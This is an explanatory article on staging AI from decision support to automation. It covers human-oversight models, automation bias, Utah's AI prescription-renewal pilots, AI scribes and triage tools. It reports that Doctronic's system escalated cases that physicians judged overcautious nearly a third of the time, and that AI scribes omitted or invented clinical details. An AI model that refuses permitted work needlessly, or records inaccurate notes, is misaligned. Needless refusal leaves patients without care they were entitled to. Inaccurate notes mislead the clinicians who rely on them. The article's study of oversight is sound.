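# Human oversight of AI decisions: moving in stages from decision support to automation

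## What does it mean to go from decision support to automation in stages?

Many organisations introduce artificial intelligence (AI) into consequential decisions in stages. At first, a system writes documents, ranks cases or gives advice, and a person decides. Later, if the organisation judges the system's record good enough, the system decides alone. The practice appears in medicine, public administration, insurance and the courts.

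Going from decision support to automation in stages is generally called staged autonomy. It means letting a system do more in steps, each conditional on evidence from the last. A stage gate is the written condition that the system must meet before it moves up. For example, a benefit office might write that the system may start refusing claims once it has made fewer than one wrong refusal in 500 over six months and a named official has taken charge of complaints. The approach is appealing because nobody has to rely on an untried system, and while the system is new, a trained person is there to catch its mistakes before they hurt people.

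### One benefit claim, four arrangements

Suppose a woman with a back injury claims a disability benefit, and a caseworker has to approve or reject the claim. Her sixty-page file contains the application form, payslips, her doctor's notes and, on page 41, a letter in which a hospital consultant explains that she can work on some days but cannot stand up on others.

The office might begin by having the system summarise the file, so that the caseworker reads one page instead of sixty and makes up her own mind. If the summary leaves out the most important fact, on page 41, she will miss it unless she goes back to the original. Used this way, the system is a documentation tool, meaning AI that writes or summarises records, notes or messages for a person to check. The Australian Government's guide to adopting AI, *Redesign your workflow*, gives an everyday example in which AI drafts an email to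 a customer and a person approves it before it goes out.

Prioritisation means using AI to order or sort cases, which determines which ones people look at first, which they examine closely, and which they never see. A caseworker still decides every claim that reaches her, but the system may have put a claim in a "routine" pile, where each one gets five minutes, or at the bottom of the list, where it waits for months.

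In decision support, the system recommends an outcome to the person who makes the decision. For example, a caseworker sees "refuse" on her screen, perhaps with a confidence score and some reasons, and accepts or overrides the recommendation.

Finally, an automated decision takes effect without a person judging the case first, as when a refusal letter goes out overnight. The software can be a neural network or just a fixed set of rules. Under a deferral rule, the system passes certain cases to a person instead of deciding them itself. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives a similar example. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS says a welfare system should alert a person and hand over the case when income records conflict with the declared income or when hardship is undocumented.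 It also lists the belief that systems will do this unprompted as a common mistake about oversight. Without an explicit handover mechanism, a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed with the case.

An office can reach the fourth arrangement without anyone approving the move, if staff routinely follow a system's recommendations. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were already operating alone. European data protection law similarly restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from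 Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that a decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies the system's output and has no real influence on the result.

### Which parts of the work the system does

An older scale of automation, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, had ten levels on a single line, so more automation always meant less human control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single line with four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model was meant to help them decide which functions to automate and how far. The three researchers thought this choice mattered because automation changes what people do as well as replacing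 some of it.

The benefit claim comes out like this:

| Arrangement | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an outcome | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summarises the file | Mostly the system | Partly the system, which selects what matters | Caseworker | Caseworker |
| AI orders the queue | System, for the ranking only | System ranks; caseworker assesses the claim | Caseworker | Caseworker |
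| AI recommends | Mostly the system | Mostly the system | System proposes; caseworker decides | Caseworker |
| AI decides | System | System | System | System |

The table suggests that even the early arrangements involve more automation than they first appear to. In the top row, the caseworker makes the whole decision, but she bases it on material that the system has gathered and partly weighed.

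The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American body that evaluates health technology, divides clinical AI into four levels in a February 2026 report on a workshop it held with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies. The report illustrates the levels with blood-pressure treatment. At Level 1, assistive AI, a device displays blood-pressure trends and the clinician decides whether to change the medication. At Level 2, semi-autonomous AI, the system recommends a change or escalates abnormal readings, and the clinician must approve. At Level 3, supervised autonomy, the system uses an approved algorithm to tell patients to change their dose, and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. At Level 4, full autonomy, the system starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician overseeing it. PHTI places most commercial products at Levels 1 and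 2 and calls Level 4 hypothetical for blood pressure, but notes a Utah pilot in which an AI system renews routine prescriptions without human involvement.

The PHTI levels are also ordered only by the degree of human oversight, so prioritisation has no level of its own. At Level 2 it appears alongside recommending, and at Level 3 a threshold determines which patients a clinician looks at. The levels do show the break between Levels 2 and 3, where the clinician stops judging every case and starts waiting for an alarm. PHTI says many health systems are uneasy about going beyond that point, and it describes the move to little or no human involvement as a considerable operational and psychological leap.

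### When a person looks

In prospective review, a person checks each output before it takes effect. In retrospective review, a person checks all outputs, or a sample of them, afterwards. For the woman with the back injury, a prospective reviewer who finds page 41 prevents the refusal, while a retrospective reviewer can restore the money only after she has gone some months without it for rent. The EDPS regards checking in real time as the most consequential kind of oversight for this reason. It gives the harsher example of a system that picks out people for arrest, where a later human assessment may free them, but only after the police have arrested them.

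A related set of terms describes the person's role. Someone *in the loop* approves each decision. Someone *on the loop* monitors the system as it acts and intervenes in exceptional cases, like the clinician at Level 3. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody follows individual cases as they happen, and a person reviews them only later, on appeal or in an audit, if at all. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in the book-length preprint *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, add a person *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. They also describe how each role tends to fail. People in the loop rubber-stamp decisions when the volume is high, people on the loop lose vigilance or tire of alerts, and people over the loop learn too late that a system's performance has drifted and that it has harmed individuals.

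Some writers use the terms more loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, define "human in the loop" as a design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into an automated system at strategic points. An official who audits fifty refusals at the end of each month could arguably qualify. A listener therefore learns very little from the claim that a system has "a human in the loop" without also knowing what the human sees, when she sees it, and whether she can change the outcome.

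### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. A caseworker makes an error of commission by accepting a recommended refusal that the consultant's letter contradicts, and an error of omission by overlooking a second income because the system did not flag it.

The distinction comes from research on aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes an experiment with eighty undergraduates at a simplified flight task. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and reported waypoints on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions on which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong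 instruction on another six.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. They underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81 or 82 per cent on average when it was 94 per cent, so blind faith does not explain these errors very well.

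But the aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The gain came entirely from the 88 events on which the aid was right. On the other 12, where the aid was silent or wrong, the aided students got about 5.6 right and the unaided students about 11.8. An organisation that looked only at the totals would have approved the aid, perhaps correctly, but would not have learned how well people caught the aid's mistakes. These were students in a simulation, and professionals with more at stake might behave differently.

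### Two things that "proven" can refer to

People who say that a system has proven itself usually mean that it performs well, which is separate from whether anyone is accountable for its decisions. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. If the benefit office's system gets 99 claims in 100 right, the hundredth claimant still needs somebody to tell her why she lost her benefit and to correct the mistake. An office can run a very accurate system and have nobody who can reopen a case, while a minister may take full responsibility for a system that gets a third of its cases wrong.

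In the early stages, accountability is rarely in question, because the person who signs the decision, or her employer, answers for it. *Organisational integration is key*, the Ministry for Regulation's official guidance for New Zealand's regulators, says accountability stays with the organisation and the legally authorised decision-maker. Accountability becomes less clear when no caseworker is involved. PHTI observes that most medical technologies have historically operated under the liability of the clinician in control, and that developers may have to take on that liability if their systems act alone. Participants in its workshop wanted clear lines of accountability before adoption, and its report treats liability as unresolved.

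This leaves a gap in any staged programme. Two years of decision support can produce thousands of cases for judging the system's performance, but almost none that show who will be accountable for it once it decides alone, because someone else was accountable during those two years.

### Three assumptions behind the staged approach

The case for going in stages rests on three assumptions, and each could be wrong.

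One assumption is that the early stages carry little risk. The Ministry for Regulation considers AI most appropriate in lower-risk functions that involve no statutory decision and no judgement of anyone's suitability, and its first example is triaging applications by risk indicators. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, accepts that lower-risk processing may justify lighter oversight. Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that an office that classifies its queue-ordering tool as low risk will check it lightly. People whose applications are placed at the bottom of the queue then depend on the office having classified the tool correctly.

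The approach also assumes that people catch the system's errors while they are still in charge. The catch rate measures this as the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The EDPS considers it unfounded to expect that human operators will inevitably notice anomalies, and warns that organisations that count on human checks may test the system itself less thoroughly.

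The last assumption is that the record from the supervised stages shows whether automation would be safe. PHTI describes a "graduated autonomy" model, in which a system earns independence by demonstrating competence over time, as a hospital resident does. Its report applies this reasoning to blood pressure, saying that evidence is building for Level 3 and Level 4 tools. But the randomised trials it cites in support tested Level 1 and Level 2 tools, where a clinician still made or approved the changes. Workshop participants also wanted evidence to cover the whole workflow, including human oversight, rather than the model's performance alone. That is sensible if the oversight will stay in place, but if it is about to be removed, the evidence describes a combination of human and model that will no longer exist.

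Jamieson and Goldfarb, in *Clinical considerations when applying machine learning to decision-support tasks versus automation*, object more broadly to treating decision support as a stepping stone to automation. They argue that decision support is not "automation lite", because its success depends on how it presents information, whether clinicians trust it and how it fits their work. Presentation hardly matters when a machine completes the task by itself. In mammography, software that marks suspicious spots on an image helps a radiologist, but the same data presented as a list of problematic pixels does not. A system's success in decision support may therefore owe much to its display, and an accurate system may do badly because its display is poor. Automation also does not have to develop from decision support. They note that its actual impact in radiology came in documentation, where speech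 recognition increasingly replaced the people who typed up radiologists' dictation.

The last two assumptions are connected. Suppose that over a year the caseworkers override only one recommendation in a hundred. The system may be right nearly every time, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking, and the override count would be the same either way. The woman's refusal would be recorded as a success even though page 41 went unread.

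## How does a staged programme work in practice?

The US state of Utah publishes the agreements behind its staged programmes, so readers can follow one from the contract to the first results. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive a state rule for one company so that it can test an AI product. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. By October 2026 the office had authorised five clinical pilots. Systems from Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI renew prescriptions, Nolla Health's system prescribes acne treatments, and Expect Fitness's system draws up exercise plans for pelvic floor problems.

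In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce announced the Doctronic pilot on 6 January as the country's first state-approved programme to let an AI system take part legally in decisions about prescription renewals. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. PHTI's description of a Utah system that renews prescriptions without human involvement therefore fits only the later stages of the plan.

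### What Doctronic's system may do

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025, and it runs for 12 months. Under its terms, a patient who has run out of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, can ask Doctronic's chatbot for a renewal instead of contacting a doctor. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the old bottle. The system matches the label to the patient's name and looks them up in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. It then asks what they take the drug for, whether it works, what side effects they have noticed and what else they take. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends the patient's pharmacy an order for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It may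 not start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

The agreement lets the system renew only the 192 drugs on an attached list. The list leaves out controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the memorandum also proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before they renew certain drugs on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban.

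The agreement also has a deferral rule, which requires the system to pass a case to a physician if the case is too complex, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing problems. Information conflicts if, for example, Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient and the pharmacist who receives the order can also ask for a physician at any point. For complexity, the agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" but does not state them.

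Every month Doctronic must tell the office how many requests its system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the system agreed. It must also give the office any complaints, reports of any harm to patients that it learns of, and a random sample of redacted conversations. Either party can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

### Three phases and the gate between them

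Doctronic's proposal, in Part 3C of Schedule B to the agreement, divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the order reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, orders go straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter.

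Press accounts have made the middle phase sound less strict than it is. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that renewals would become autonomous once physicians had checked 250 in a class of drugs. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) reported that the company would sample 10 per cent of cases in phase two. Under the agreement, sampling starts only after physicians have reviewed the renewals of 1,250 patients.

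However, the agreement sets no pass mark for any of the measures Doctronic will track. These start with the system's approval rate, its agreement with physicians and the share of orders that reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. If physicians had rejected a third of the renewals, Doctronic would still have met the only numerical requirement in the text, which was 250 patients. The office could have stepped in under its general powers, but the agreement did not require it to.

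The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter practice. A tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate with the clinicians who check it, and it does not advance if it misses a benchmark. This description fits some of the later pilots better than it fits the agreement Doctronic signed.

The office has since changed the gate so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. The original version required 250 patients across 192 drugs, on average little more than one patient per drug. Doctronic could have passed mostly on common blood-pressure tablets and then renewed antidepressants by itself after physicians had seen only a few such cases. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will now review at least 2,250 prescriptions in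 advance. The blood thinner class has only five drugs, so it might stay under full review long after the blood-pressure drugs have left it.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician supported the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. The system escalated the remaining 28 per cent of requests, and physicians considered 31 per cent of these escalations overcautious.

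At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and escalate the other 280. The first physician would accept about 655 of the renewals and query about 65. Physicians would agree with about 193 of the escalations and find about 87 overcautious. The first physician and the system would therefore agree on about 85 per cent of all requests, compared with 91 per cent of recommended renewals. In more than half of the disagreements, the physician would consider the system too cautious.

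State officials seem content with the system's overcaution. TechTarget quotes the office as saying that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and that nobody is rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. If it does, the system that enters phase two will differ somewhat from the one physicians checked in phase one.

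The 97 per cent figure is open to some doubt because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had queried, and so could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Nobody rechecked the 655 or so renewals that the first physician had accepted, which is where any overlooked mistakes would be. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That may well be true, but a second opinion on only the disputed cases cannot establish it.

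The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information that the chatbot had gathered. Suppose that during a hospital stay a month earlier, a doctor had told the man on amlodipine to stop taking it, and he did not mention this to the chatbot. The reviewer would see a consistent file and approve the renewal, just as the caseworker with a one-page summary would miss page 41. Surescripts might not help, because it records which prescriptions a pharmacy filled, not what happened in hospital.

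To address this problem, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended in its memorandum that Doctronic encourage patients to let it obtain their full health record or to have a video appointment before it renews a prescription, and that it record why any patient declines. The office argued that requiring one or the other would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 per cent of Utah adults on one estimate and may have the most to gain.

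Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small and does not give the number of cases, so it is hard to judge how much chance could have affected the percentages. The state has begun an independent review to validate the company's data.

A little evidence on harm comes from *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted about three months into the pilot. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of its system's disagreements with physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

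### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians, called for the programme's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that renewals are not routine paperwork, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, and decide whether the dose is still right. Without this review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

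The state refused a day later. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the two agencies pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch. They invited the board to review the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest experts. The office later set up a joint working group with the board.

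The state's reply was accurate about phase one, but the board was objecting to what would come after it. Once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, the state's main reason for refusing to suspend the pilot no longer applies.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addresses the medical argument more directly in its May 2026 memorandum, arguing that ordinary renewals often fall short of what the board describes. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little attention to each, and pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record. The office accepts, however, that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient, and that missing history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's system handles.

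The disagreement is largely about what to compare the system with. The board compares it with a physician who does the job properly, while the office compares it with the care that patients actually get. The office's comparison seems more relevant for patients who would otherwise go without their medicine. But the memorandum concedes that precise national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals are limited, so the office cannot say how far actual care falls short of the board's standard.

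The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the country, objects more generally. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in January that using AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and clinicians (Becker's Hospital Review). By the autumn he was saying that systems that practise medicine on their own must meet the same high standards as people, and that he doubted they could (HealthDay, 2026).

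In May, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. Public criticism prompted the new safeguards, although clinicians had already reviewed the list before launch. An agreement rate would probably not have revealed the problem, since a physician can agree with each renewal of a drug that should not have been on the list.

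### Liability and widening scope

The pilot's documents leave some doubt about who is liable when a renewal harms a patient, and the company already hopes to expand what its system is allowed to do.

Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The agreement had preserved patients' right to sue, but a patient who accepted these terms could apparently have signed that right away. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

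A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, and the office presents this as a guarantee that somebody is accountable. But in the agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing, which would normally discipline physicians, promises not to take action against a Doctronic physician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. An injured patient can still go to court.

Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. Oskowitz imagines AI ordering and interpreting tests so that each doctor could look after thousands more patients, according to ABC News. Utah's slides for the board mention about 40 new proposals, and within ten months of announcing a pilot limited to renewals, the state had approved one in which AI writes first prescriptions.

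### How the later pilots differ

Legion Health's agreement, which TechRepublic covered in *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), has a narrower scope and a much stricter gate. The system renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but not benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement, patients go straight to a clinician for reasons including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy and severe side effects. Physicians must agree with the system on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000.

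Nolla Health began treating patients in Utah on 5 October 2026. Its app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face and chooses among eight creams and gels. The app makes the original treatment decision, whereas a prescription renewal continues one a physician has already made. To compensate, the drugs are milder. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told reporters that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app must turn away minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

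HealthDay reports that physicians will review prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, and at least 10 per cent each month from then on. The state says two physicians check each prescription in the first stage, although HealthDay mentions only one. According to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, Nolla can advance only with the office's approval, at least 95 per cent agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are cases that the system must hand to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug.

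| Pilot | Reviewed before the order goes out | Reviewed afterwards | Later sampling | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | None stated |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

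Doctronic's early results show that the wording of a gate can determine whether a system passes. The first physician's agreement rate of 91 per cent would fail both Nolla's gate and Legion's, while the combined rate of 97 per cent would pass Nolla's but still fail Legion's. A company that is allowed to choose whose agreement counts can therefore raise its score by six points without changing any renewals. The pilots cover different drugs, so these comparisons do not rank the systems.

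Nolla's pilot can also return to an earlier stage. According to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in pilots of this type must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. The system then loses its autonomy, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's agreement, as signed, lets the office decide whether to respond this way. The office also consulted the Medical Licensing Board this time. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

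The other two pilots follow the same pattern. August AI's system renews long-term medication for stable adults and screens them for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. At first, a prescriber checks each refill. Expect Fitness's system assigns women a diagnosis code from a questionnaire and drafts home exercises for problems such as incontinence, which a physical therapist initially reviews. Both companies need written approval before reducing human oversight.

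### Where the pilots stand

When the Associated Press reported on Doctronic in July 2026, the company expected to reach full automation soon, but every renewal still went through a physician. It is unclear whether Doctronic or any of the other companies has left phase one since then. By early November, Nolla had been treating patients for only a month.

Doctronic's 12 months under its agreement with Utah ran out in late October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state extended them. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says it may grant up to two. In late October, the office's public guidance still described any continuation as a decision the office had to make.

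## Do documentation and prioritisation tools already shape the decision?

The physicians who review Doctronic's renewals in Utah make their own decisions, but they work from a file that a chatbot put together. Documentation and prioritisation tools put decision-makers in a similar position at the earliest stage of a programme, when most people would consider the risk low. These tools make no recommendations, but a documentation tool affects what the decision-maker knows about a case, and a prioritisation tool affects whether she looks at it at all.

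Tony Bader, a technology executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a final signature identifies who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. His article is an opinion piece. How much documentation and prioritisation tools matter in practice depends on how often they go wrong and whether anybody notices.

### How an error in a note reaches someone who never sees the source

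An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Suppose the woman with the back injury tells her doctor that she can work on good days but cannot stand up on bad ones, and the draft mentions only the good days. The doctor heard the conversation, so she can fix the note from memory if she reads it carefully that day. If she signs it unchanged, it enters the medical record, and later readers will not have heard the conversation. A copy then goes to the benefit office. If no other document mentions the woman's bad days, the caseworker could read all sixty pages of the file and still not find out about them.

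Omissions can be harder to spot than invented facts, because a note with something missing can still read perfectly well. An invented fact might look odd, such as a diabetes diagnosis for a patient who takes no diabetes drugs.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of error at a Californian health system. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18 per cent and invented statements in 11.5 per cent. They also found that 9.3 per cent contained something that had come up in the appointment but did not belong in the note as written, such as an anxiety drug that the patient's spouse was taking. About two-thirds of the drafts had no faults, but the physicians judged that 19 drafts, or 5.3 per cent, contained an error that could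 cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

If the same share held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would have contained a potentially serious error. This estimate is rough because the physicians were volunteers who rated their own notes. The researchers also did not compare the signed notes with recordings to see how many errors remained. According to the vendor's count of edits for 960 notes, physicians left 15 per cent unchanged. This need not mean neglect, since most drafts needed no correction. However, one physician changed 1.9 per cent of the words on average and another changed 69.3 per cent, and differences between the drafts alone are unlikely to explain such a gap.

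The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports worse results from a purchasing exercise. The province had each scribe transcribe two conversations between health workers and patients, and evaluators found inaccuracies in the notes from most of the 20 systems it later approved. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that the tests are several years old and that newer scribes are better. He may be right, and two conversations are a very short test, but the province approved the systems on those results.

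Doctors also leave things out when they write notes themselves. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments, one by the clinician and one by a scribe. The scribe's notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94 for the clinicians' notes) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). The sample was small, but these results suggest that a scribe might have been more likely than a busy doctor to record the woman's bad days, and slightly more likely to get something wrong.

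### The time that scribes save

Scribes save time, but estimates of how much vary considerably. Rotenstein and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adoption was associated with about 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of about 73 seconds per patient, or 28 per cent, in an emergency department. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which the time spent on each note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users, so the scribe itself may have saved only 12 seconds per note.

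Doctors also seem to feel better with scribes. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a randomised trial in which two commercial products, DAX and Nabla, improved clinicians' scores on a well-being questionnaire. DAX also reduced their reported workload. Less exhausted doctors may well make better decisions, but a well-being questionnaire doesn't measure decision quality.

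Checking an AI scribe's notes uses up some of the time the scribe saves. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that a scribe cut documentation time by 69 per cent in simulated consultations, but doctors spent extra time reviewing and editing its notes, and the consultations as a whole were not significantly shorter. An emergency physician who saves 73 seconds per patient would lose most of that time by spending one more minute checking each note.

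### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Many American health systems also use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages to their doctors. These replies can amount to decisions about care. If a parent writes about a sick child and the reply attributes the illness to a stomach bug, the child will probably stay at home.

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 clinics each received 18 messages with drafted replies, which they could edit before sending (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the drafts contained errors (listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*). One misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible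 blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach virus.

Only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four drafts, and on average they missed two-thirds of the errors. Depending on the error, seven to nine doctors sent the faulty draft unedited. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 failed to deal with each error properly, so at least four doctors edited each faulty draft but left the problem in. Afterwards, 15 of the 20 said the drafts were safe to use.

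The study was small, and no real patient was waiting for a reply. Nobody answered the same messages without AI, so the study cannot show how many doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis unaided. But the doctors had more to go on than a caseworker with a one-page summary, because they could read the patient's own message.

Doctors seem more selective in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all the ones they used. This probably makes the drafts safer but less useful. The time savings were inconsistent, and errors in drafts can slow doctors down, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors.

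### The files nobody opens

A doctor has a chance to correct a faulty draft before sending it, but the cases that a prioritisation tool puts at the bottom of the list may have no reviewer.

Suppose a benefit office receives 1,000 applications a month, and its staff have time to examine 200 closely. One hundred of the 1,000 contain a serious mistake or a false statement. If staff picked 200 at random, they would find about 20 of these. With a tool that puts the applications most likely to have problems first, they find 60, three times as many for the same work.

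The other 40 problems are among the 800 files that nobody examined, and the office does not know how many it missed. If it had missed 140, its records would still show 200 files examined and 60 problems found. The tool would be much less impressive, though, because 200 files picked at random would then have contained about 40 problems. Mistakes at the top of the list are easier to count, since staff open the file, find nothing wrong and can record a false alarm.

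The records can also mislead the office about who causes the problems. Suppose half the applications come from the north of the city and half from the south, and one in ten from each area has a problem. The tool selects 150 northern files and 50 southern ones, and its choices within each area are no better than chance. Staff find 15 problems in the north and five in the south. If developers train the next version on these findings without allowing for how many files staff opened in each area, it will rate northern applicants as three times as likely to cause problems, and staff will open even more of their files.

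Whether a high or a low rank is harmful depends on what staff do with the file. A low rank can harm a patient by delaying a radiologist's review of her X-ray, while a high rank can harm an honest welfare applicant by prompting a fraud inquiry. In child welfare, where Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help screen reports, a high score can contribute to a needless investigation that harms a family, and a low score can contribute to a child at risk being left without one.

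### Amsterdam's Smart Check

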